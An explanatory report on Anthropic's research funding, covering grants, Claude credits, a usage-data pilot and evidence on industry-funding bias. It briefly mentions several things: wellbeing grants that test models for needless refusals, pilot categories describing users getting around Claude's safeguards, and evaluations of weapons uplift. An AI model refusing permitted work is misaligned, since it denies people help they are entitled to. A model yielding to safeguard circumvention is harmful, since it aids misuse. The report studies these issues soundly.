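| 2025 economics awards | Anthropic's list, other ideas welcome | Anthropic's staff choose | Mostly cash | Recipients asked to share findings |
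| $200 million fund | Five priorities, other ideas welcome | Reviewers not named | Presumably cash | Early sharing preferred |
| 2026 usage-data pilot | The researchers' own questions | Groups Anthropic already knew | Access to data | Anthropic ran the analysis and reviewed the results |

Anthropic influences outside research most consistently by choosing who gets grants and credits, and it has much less say over what recipients publish. Under the AI for Science rules, Anthropic keeps sole discretion over who gets credits but has no right to approve papers.

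### Topics and interests

The funding could serve at least three of Anthropic's interests. One is its legal purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic also wants governments to adopt certain policies, and it wants to sell Claude.

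The 2024 call for evaluations fits Anthropic's safety mission best, but it also fits the company's policy positions. Anthropic has given money to Public First Action, a political organisation whose priorities, according to Anthropic, include targeted regulation of AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Both dangers were prominent in the call. A test that showed a model helping someone build a weapon would strengthen the case for regulation, but it could also force Anthropic to add expensive safeguards, so the company's policy and commercial interests conflicted here.

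Public First Action also supports export controls on AI chips, which would slow Anthropic's Chinese rivals. None of Anthropic's main funding calls asked for research on those controls, so the funding didn't follow all of the company's policy positions. The funding matches those positions most closely in economics, where the $200 million fund will pay for tests of several of Anthropic's proposals.

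Of the programs, AI for Science best fits Anthropic's sales interests. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic takes aim at biotech with Claude for Life Sciences* (2025) reported that Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who runs the life sciences business, wanted a "meaningful percentage" of the world's life science work to run on Claude, as he said was already true of coding. A PhD student who uses free credits to learn to analyse her data with Claude may well ask for it when she joins a drug company.

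Anthropic is fairly open about its own interest in this funding. *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) presents scientists' greater use of Claude as a way to speed up discovery, and Anthropic advertises its seats for laboratories as "no cost to start". Its clearest statement is in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), which lists discounts for scientific institutions among the activities that have both a public benefit and "for-profit value". The post doesn't mention AI for Science, but free credits are a 100% discount, so the same reasoning should apply.

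Biology research serves both Anthropic's mission and its sales, so its prominence in the funding is not evidence of which mattered more. Topics that serve only one of them are more informative. Many rare diseases have too few patients to support a large market, and mathematicians will probably never be a major source of revenue. Anthropic also kept its strongest models from most biologists for safety reasons, which a company interested only in winning them as customers would be unlikely to do.

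The wellbeing grants pay outsiders to test how AI models affect their users, including people in distress. Anthropic wants the tests to catch needless refusals as well as harmful answers. A bad result could embarrass Anthropic, though the grants may also earn it some goodwill.

Some awkward subjects don't appear in Anthropic's calls. One is the use of copyrighted books to train AI, although Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated copies. Competition between AI companies is missing from both economics lists. In the agenda for the $200 million fund, Anthropic invites work on communities that host large AI facilities. It asks about investing in jobs, services and amenities, but not about whether the data centres raise residents' electricity bills.

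### Choosing the people

A funder can shift a field's findings without influencing any single researcher. Suppose 100 teams study whether AI saves office workers time, and each publishes one paper a year. Forty use a method that tends to find large savings, and 60 use one that tends to find small savings. A company then funds 20 of the first 40 teams, which lets each of them publish a second paper. The first method now produces 60 of 120 papers a year, so its share of the literature rises from 40% to half, even though nobody has changed a result or done dishonest work.

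In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), the philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner used a computer model to show that industry can bias a field by funding scientists whose methods already favour its products, even if every scientist is honest. The model does not show how often this happens.

There is no evidence that Anthropic has selected people this way. But it hasn't published the recipients of the 2024 call or the 2025 economics awards, so outsiders can't compare the winners with the applicants it turned down.

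AI for Science applicants also select themselves, which creates a milder bias that Anthropic doesn't control. Scientists who distrust language models are unlikely to apply for Claude credits, so most of the published projects will come from people who already expected Claude to help. This bias remains even when a university or government agency picks the recipients.

### Paying in Claude

Credits can't pay for the same test on GPT or Gemini, so many teams will study only Claude.

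In safety research, API credits may work against Anthropic's interests, because more research on Claude means more published faults in Claude. In research on how well AI helps scientists, they probably favour the company, because the success stories are about Claude and nobody learns whether a cheaper model would have done as well. Over several years, credits can also make an institution dependent on one supplier.

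Cash avoids most of these problems, so by this standard the economics programs are better designed than the science ones.

### The usage-data pilot

Researchers who need a company's private data depend on that company more than those who need only its money, because they can't get the data anywhere else. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), a report by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, recommended that AI companies pilot larger programs for sharing usage data with researchers. Anthropic's 2026 pilot did roughly this. In its account of the pilot, Anthropic conceded that the analyses AI companies publish often answer "the lab's questions" rather than those of outside researchers, which is a fair description of Anthropic's own Economic Index.

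Anthropic worked with a Stanford University lab that studies language technology, an Oxford University lab that studies how people process information, and the independent evaluator METR. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the company chose groups with expertise it lacked, and that it already knew and trusted all three. Choosing trusted groups is sensible for a pilot, but a group that had publicly fallen out with Anthropic would have had little chance of taking part.

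Each group wrote its own questions, such as what kind of guidance a user wants. Claude then answered them for each of about 250,000 conversations per group, from April and May 2026. The software sorted similar answers into categories and reported the size of each. Anthropic ran the analysis on its own servers, and the outside researchers never saw the conversations.

The groups had some early results by August:

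- **Stanford:** In more than half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. This was most common when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. People set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations.
- **Oxford:** Users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and to push back when it refused or disagreed. This doesn't show which caused which, since an annoyed user may also make requests that Claude is more likely to refuse.
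- **METR:** Newer models seemed to save programmers more time than older ones.

METR's result depends on Claude's guesses of how long each task would have taken without AI. METR found that these guesses correlated with known times from an earlier study, but guesses can correlate perfectly with the true times and still be too high. If a task takes an hour without AI and 40 minutes with Claude, the saving is 20 minutes. If Claude guesses that it would have taken two hours without AI, the apparent saving is 80 minutes. A constant error like this wouldn't by itself make newer models look better than older ones, so METR's comparison between models is more reliable than any estimate of the total time saved.

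The contracts let Anthropic review the findings only for user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. They explicitly allowed the groups to publish results inconvenient for Anthropic. Confidential information is the broadest of the four categories, since a company can call many things confidential, but Anthropic didn't report removing anything for that reason.

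Anthropic edited or removed some of the categories before handing over the results. These covered about 4.3% of Stanford's conversations (roughly 10,700), 3.9% of Oxford's and 3.0% of METR's. Anthropic said these categories described how users got around Claude's safeguards, and it gave the researchers a brief reason each time. It also withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had produced misleading categories. Anthropic was probably right, but the Oxford team couldn't check this against the conversations.

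Anthropic influenced the findings more by choosing which conversations to include. It left out business customers and all API users, so the groups couldn't study how companies build Claude into their operations, which is what an economist interested in job losses would most want to know.

The groups also had less chance to improve their questions than Anthropic's staff, who normally refine them over several weeks. The outside groups practised on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, and then had one full run on Claude data. WildChat has more casual and creative conversations than the Claude data, and some questions that worked well on it gave misleading categories when run on Claude data. These errors don't necessarily make Anthropic look better. If a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even when nothing went wrong.

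Anthropic published the results that the groups received. Other researchers can use them to check the groups' interpretations, but not how Claude sorted the conversations. Anthropic also paid for a privacy test in which specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed.

Meta ran a comparable project on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Michael Wagner, its independent academic observer, judged the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission", because Meta's staff controlled the data and shaped much of the agenda. Anthropic's partners had more freedom to choose their questions, but the phrase describes their access to data quite well.

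Anthropic hasn't decided how far to expand the program. It found the pilot slow and expensive to run, and it now has a form for researchers who want to take part.

### What research on industry funding has found

Most of the evidence on company funding comes from medicine. Lundh and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who paid for them. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion.

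The difference doesn't prove bias, because companies may be good at choosing which drugs to test. The reviewers also found no general sign that sponsored studies were less careful by the usual standards. Those standards mostly measure how well a trial follows its design, and they can miss a design that favours the sponsor.

Trials of antipsychotic drugs are a good example. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) examined trials that compared these drugs with each other. In 90% of the company-sponsored trials, the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug. The drugs can't all be better than each other, so the design or reporting of the trials must have influenced the results, for example through the choice of doses.

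Companies have also left unfavourable trials unpublished. Turner and colleagues (2008) used the FDA's records to trace 74 antidepressant trials. Journals had published 37 of the 38 trials that the agency considered positive. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and three were published with results that matched the agency's judgement.

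Anthropic's funding may favour research on topics relevant to the company. Fabbri and colleagues (2018) reviewed 36 papers on how sponsorship affects research agendas, mainly in medicine and nutrition, and found that companies tended to favour questions about things they could sell. A food company, for example, might fund research on a new ingredient but not on eating less. Even if each study were accurate, the field as a whole could neglect the second question.

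There is much less evidence about AI. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, examined computer science faculty at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. The paper shows how common this funding was but not how it affected the research, and four elite universities are a poor guide to the rest.

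The closest evidence on the effects of funding comes from research on social media. Bak-Coleman, the critic of AI evaluators, and his colleagues reported in 2026 that about half of the social media research in leading journals had ties to the industry, most of them undisclosed. Researchers with ties paid less attention to the effects of the platforms' own design. This finding is also a correlation, and researchers who are less suspicious of platforms may be more willing to work with them.

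The medical results apply most to Anthropic's funding when a recipient tests Claude itself, as in a safety evaluation or a comparison of AI tools for biologists. They apply less to a geneticist who uses Claude to read papers, because her conclusions about a gene don't affect Anthropic's sales. The $200 million fund is somewhere in between, since it will test policies that Anthropic recommended.

Drug companies also often design the trial, own the data and help write the paper. Anthropic's published terms give it none of these powers over credit recipients, which is a good reason to expect a smaller effect. But regulators require companies to register most drug trials and report the results, which let Turner and colleagues find the unpublished ones. Nobody keeps a similar record of Claude projects, so failed ones can go unreported without anyone hiding them. The findings about topics apply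 to nearly all the programs, because Anthropic writes the calls for proposals.

### Unwelcome results

If Anthropic's support seriously constrained researchers, their results would rarely embarrass it. There isn't enough public information to test this properly, because for most programs nobody can match recipients with papers. But a few cases show that unwelcome results are possible.

METR uses free tokens from AI companies, but in November 2026 it judged that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed one of the company's warning thresholds. In 2025, METR published an experiment in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI, mostly Claude models. Those models are now old, but the result was bad publicity for AI coding tools. Anthropic still chose METR for the usage-data pilot and for another study of programmers' productivity.

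The best example from AI for Science of work that ran against Anthropic's interests is a mild one. Ai and colleagues built a small model as a partial substitute for Claude. In the pilot, Stanford's result on legal and financial questions could be awkward for Anthropic because it shows people relying on Claude where mistakes are expensive. It could also be good advertising because it shows how much people trust Claude.

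No known papers have come from the 2025 economics awards, so they can't add to these cases. Anthropic did publish the symposium's proposals to tax AI companies, but publicising a tax that may never happen is easier for a company than publicising a finding that its product harms people now.

### The case for Anthropic's choices

Every funder picks topics. A cancer charity funds cancer research, and the Gates Foundation has strong views on which diseases matter. Governments also choose topics, sometimes for political reasons. It is reasonable for Anthropic not to support all research equally, since it knows much more about AI than about fields like medieval history.

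Some topics Anthropic funded also had few other funders. In 2024, not many organisations would pay a virologist to test whether a language model helps people make weapons. Few governments now pay for trials of policies for a crisis that may not happen. Without Anthropic's money, many studies in these fields would probably not have happened, and a study with an imperfect funder is usually better than none. This argument is much weaker for ordinary biology, which has many large funders, though few of them offer free use of models.

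Anthropic also invited proposals outside its lists in both economics programs, although the $200 million fund favours the company's priorities. A researcher who would need three months to write a proposal for a $10 million trial will probably choose one of those priorities. The invitation would be more credible if Anthropic published how many awards went to projects outside the lists.

These arguments support Anthropic choosing broad topics more than they support it choosing which proposals to fund. If Anthropic set the topics and outside experts chose the proposals, it would lose little except control over that choice.

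### OpenAI's and Google's credits

Other AI companies also give researchers access to their products. OpenAI runs a Researcher Access Program for work on the responsible use of AI, its risks and its effects on society. Google has a scheme for academic use of its cloud computing service.

| | Anthropic's AI for Science | OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | Google Cloud research credits |
|---|---|---|---|
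| Topics | Mainly natural sciences | Safety, fairness and social effects of AI | Any field |
| Largest award | $20,000 at first, later $50,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 for faculty, $1,000 for PhD students |
| What the credits buy | Generally available Claude models | OpenAI's publicly available models | Google's cloud services, including ordinary servers and storage |

Anthropic's largest science award is now 50 times the size of OpenAI's, but the two programs have different purposes. OpenAI's program is closer to Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program, since both mainly pay for research on AI itself. OpenAI's listed topics include how people could misuse its API and how outsiders might test for this, so the company is inviting people to look for faults in its product.

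OpenAI is especially interested in early-stage researchers with little money, whereas AI for Science judges merit partly by a team's credentials. OpenAI's recipients have 12 months to spend the credits, twice as long as in AI for Science, but OpenAI reviews applications only once every three months and doesn't renew awards. It refers applicants to its sharing and publication policy. Researchers must follow its usage rules and can appeal if they believe it has wrongly suspended them over safety work.

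All three companies fund researchers with their own products, so Anthropic isn't unusual in this. Google's credits give researchers the most choice because they also cover computing unrelated to AI.

### The sums and Anthropic's size

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. That is about $183 million a day, which helps show how large the company's commitments are relative to its revenue.

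| Support | Value | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 economics awards, at most | $2.75 million | 22 minutes |
| Wellbeing grants | $5 million | 39 minutes |
| AI for Science, if 300 projects got $20,000 each | $6 million | 47 minutes |
| First 10,000 seats for scientists, at most | $10.2 million | 80 minutes |
| Genesis Mission, over three years | $150 million | 20 hours |
| Economic Futures Research Fund | $200 million | 26 hours |

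Together these come to about two days' revenue. Anthropic has enormous computing bills to pay from that revenue, but the credits in the table cost it less than their face value. The company could afford much more. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, and the $200 million fund is about 0.15% of that.

Anthropic is more likely to steer research on AI and jobs than research on disease, even though the science program is the one that fits its sales interests. In the early 2020s, the part of the US National Science Foundation that covers all the social, behavioural and economic sciences had a budget of roughly $300 million a year. Anthropic's fund for research on AI and jobs is two-thirds of that, for a much narrower subject. In biomedicine, the US government spends more than $45 billion a year through the National Institutes of Health, so a few million dollars in Claude credits can't change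 the field's priorities much.

Anthropic's securities filings do not seem to have disclosed a total for donated credits or research grants. A company can count the computing behind free credits among its other running costs, so it may have no separate figure to report. In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg reported that figures shown to prospective investors included a large non-cash expense related to upcoming donations to nonprofits. That expense probably reflects gifts of shares, so it offers little information about research credits.

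Anthropic's planned Public Benefit Fund would be far larger than any of the research programs. On October 18, 2026, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to the fund, if stockholders approve. The board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. For every $100 billion that Anthropic is worth, the initial stake would be worth $5 billion, or 25 times the Economic Futures Research Fund.

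Anthropic gave AI's effect on workers as an example of what the new fund might address. It mentioned the $200 million it had already committed to the subject and said that "bolder approaches may be needed", such as large donations to charities or direct payments to groups of people. It also promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. But the fund would be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so moving money into it wouldn't by itself make the decisions independent of Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted three days later that Anthropic hadn't disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its support.

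The timing invited some suspicion because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Gamboa (2026) reports in *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares* that critics think AI companies use donations to win goodwill while many people are worried about the technology. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said the company's status as a public benefit corporation helps outsiders understand its intentions and hold it to them. Outsiders could do that more easily if Anthropic published who received its research money and what the recipients found.
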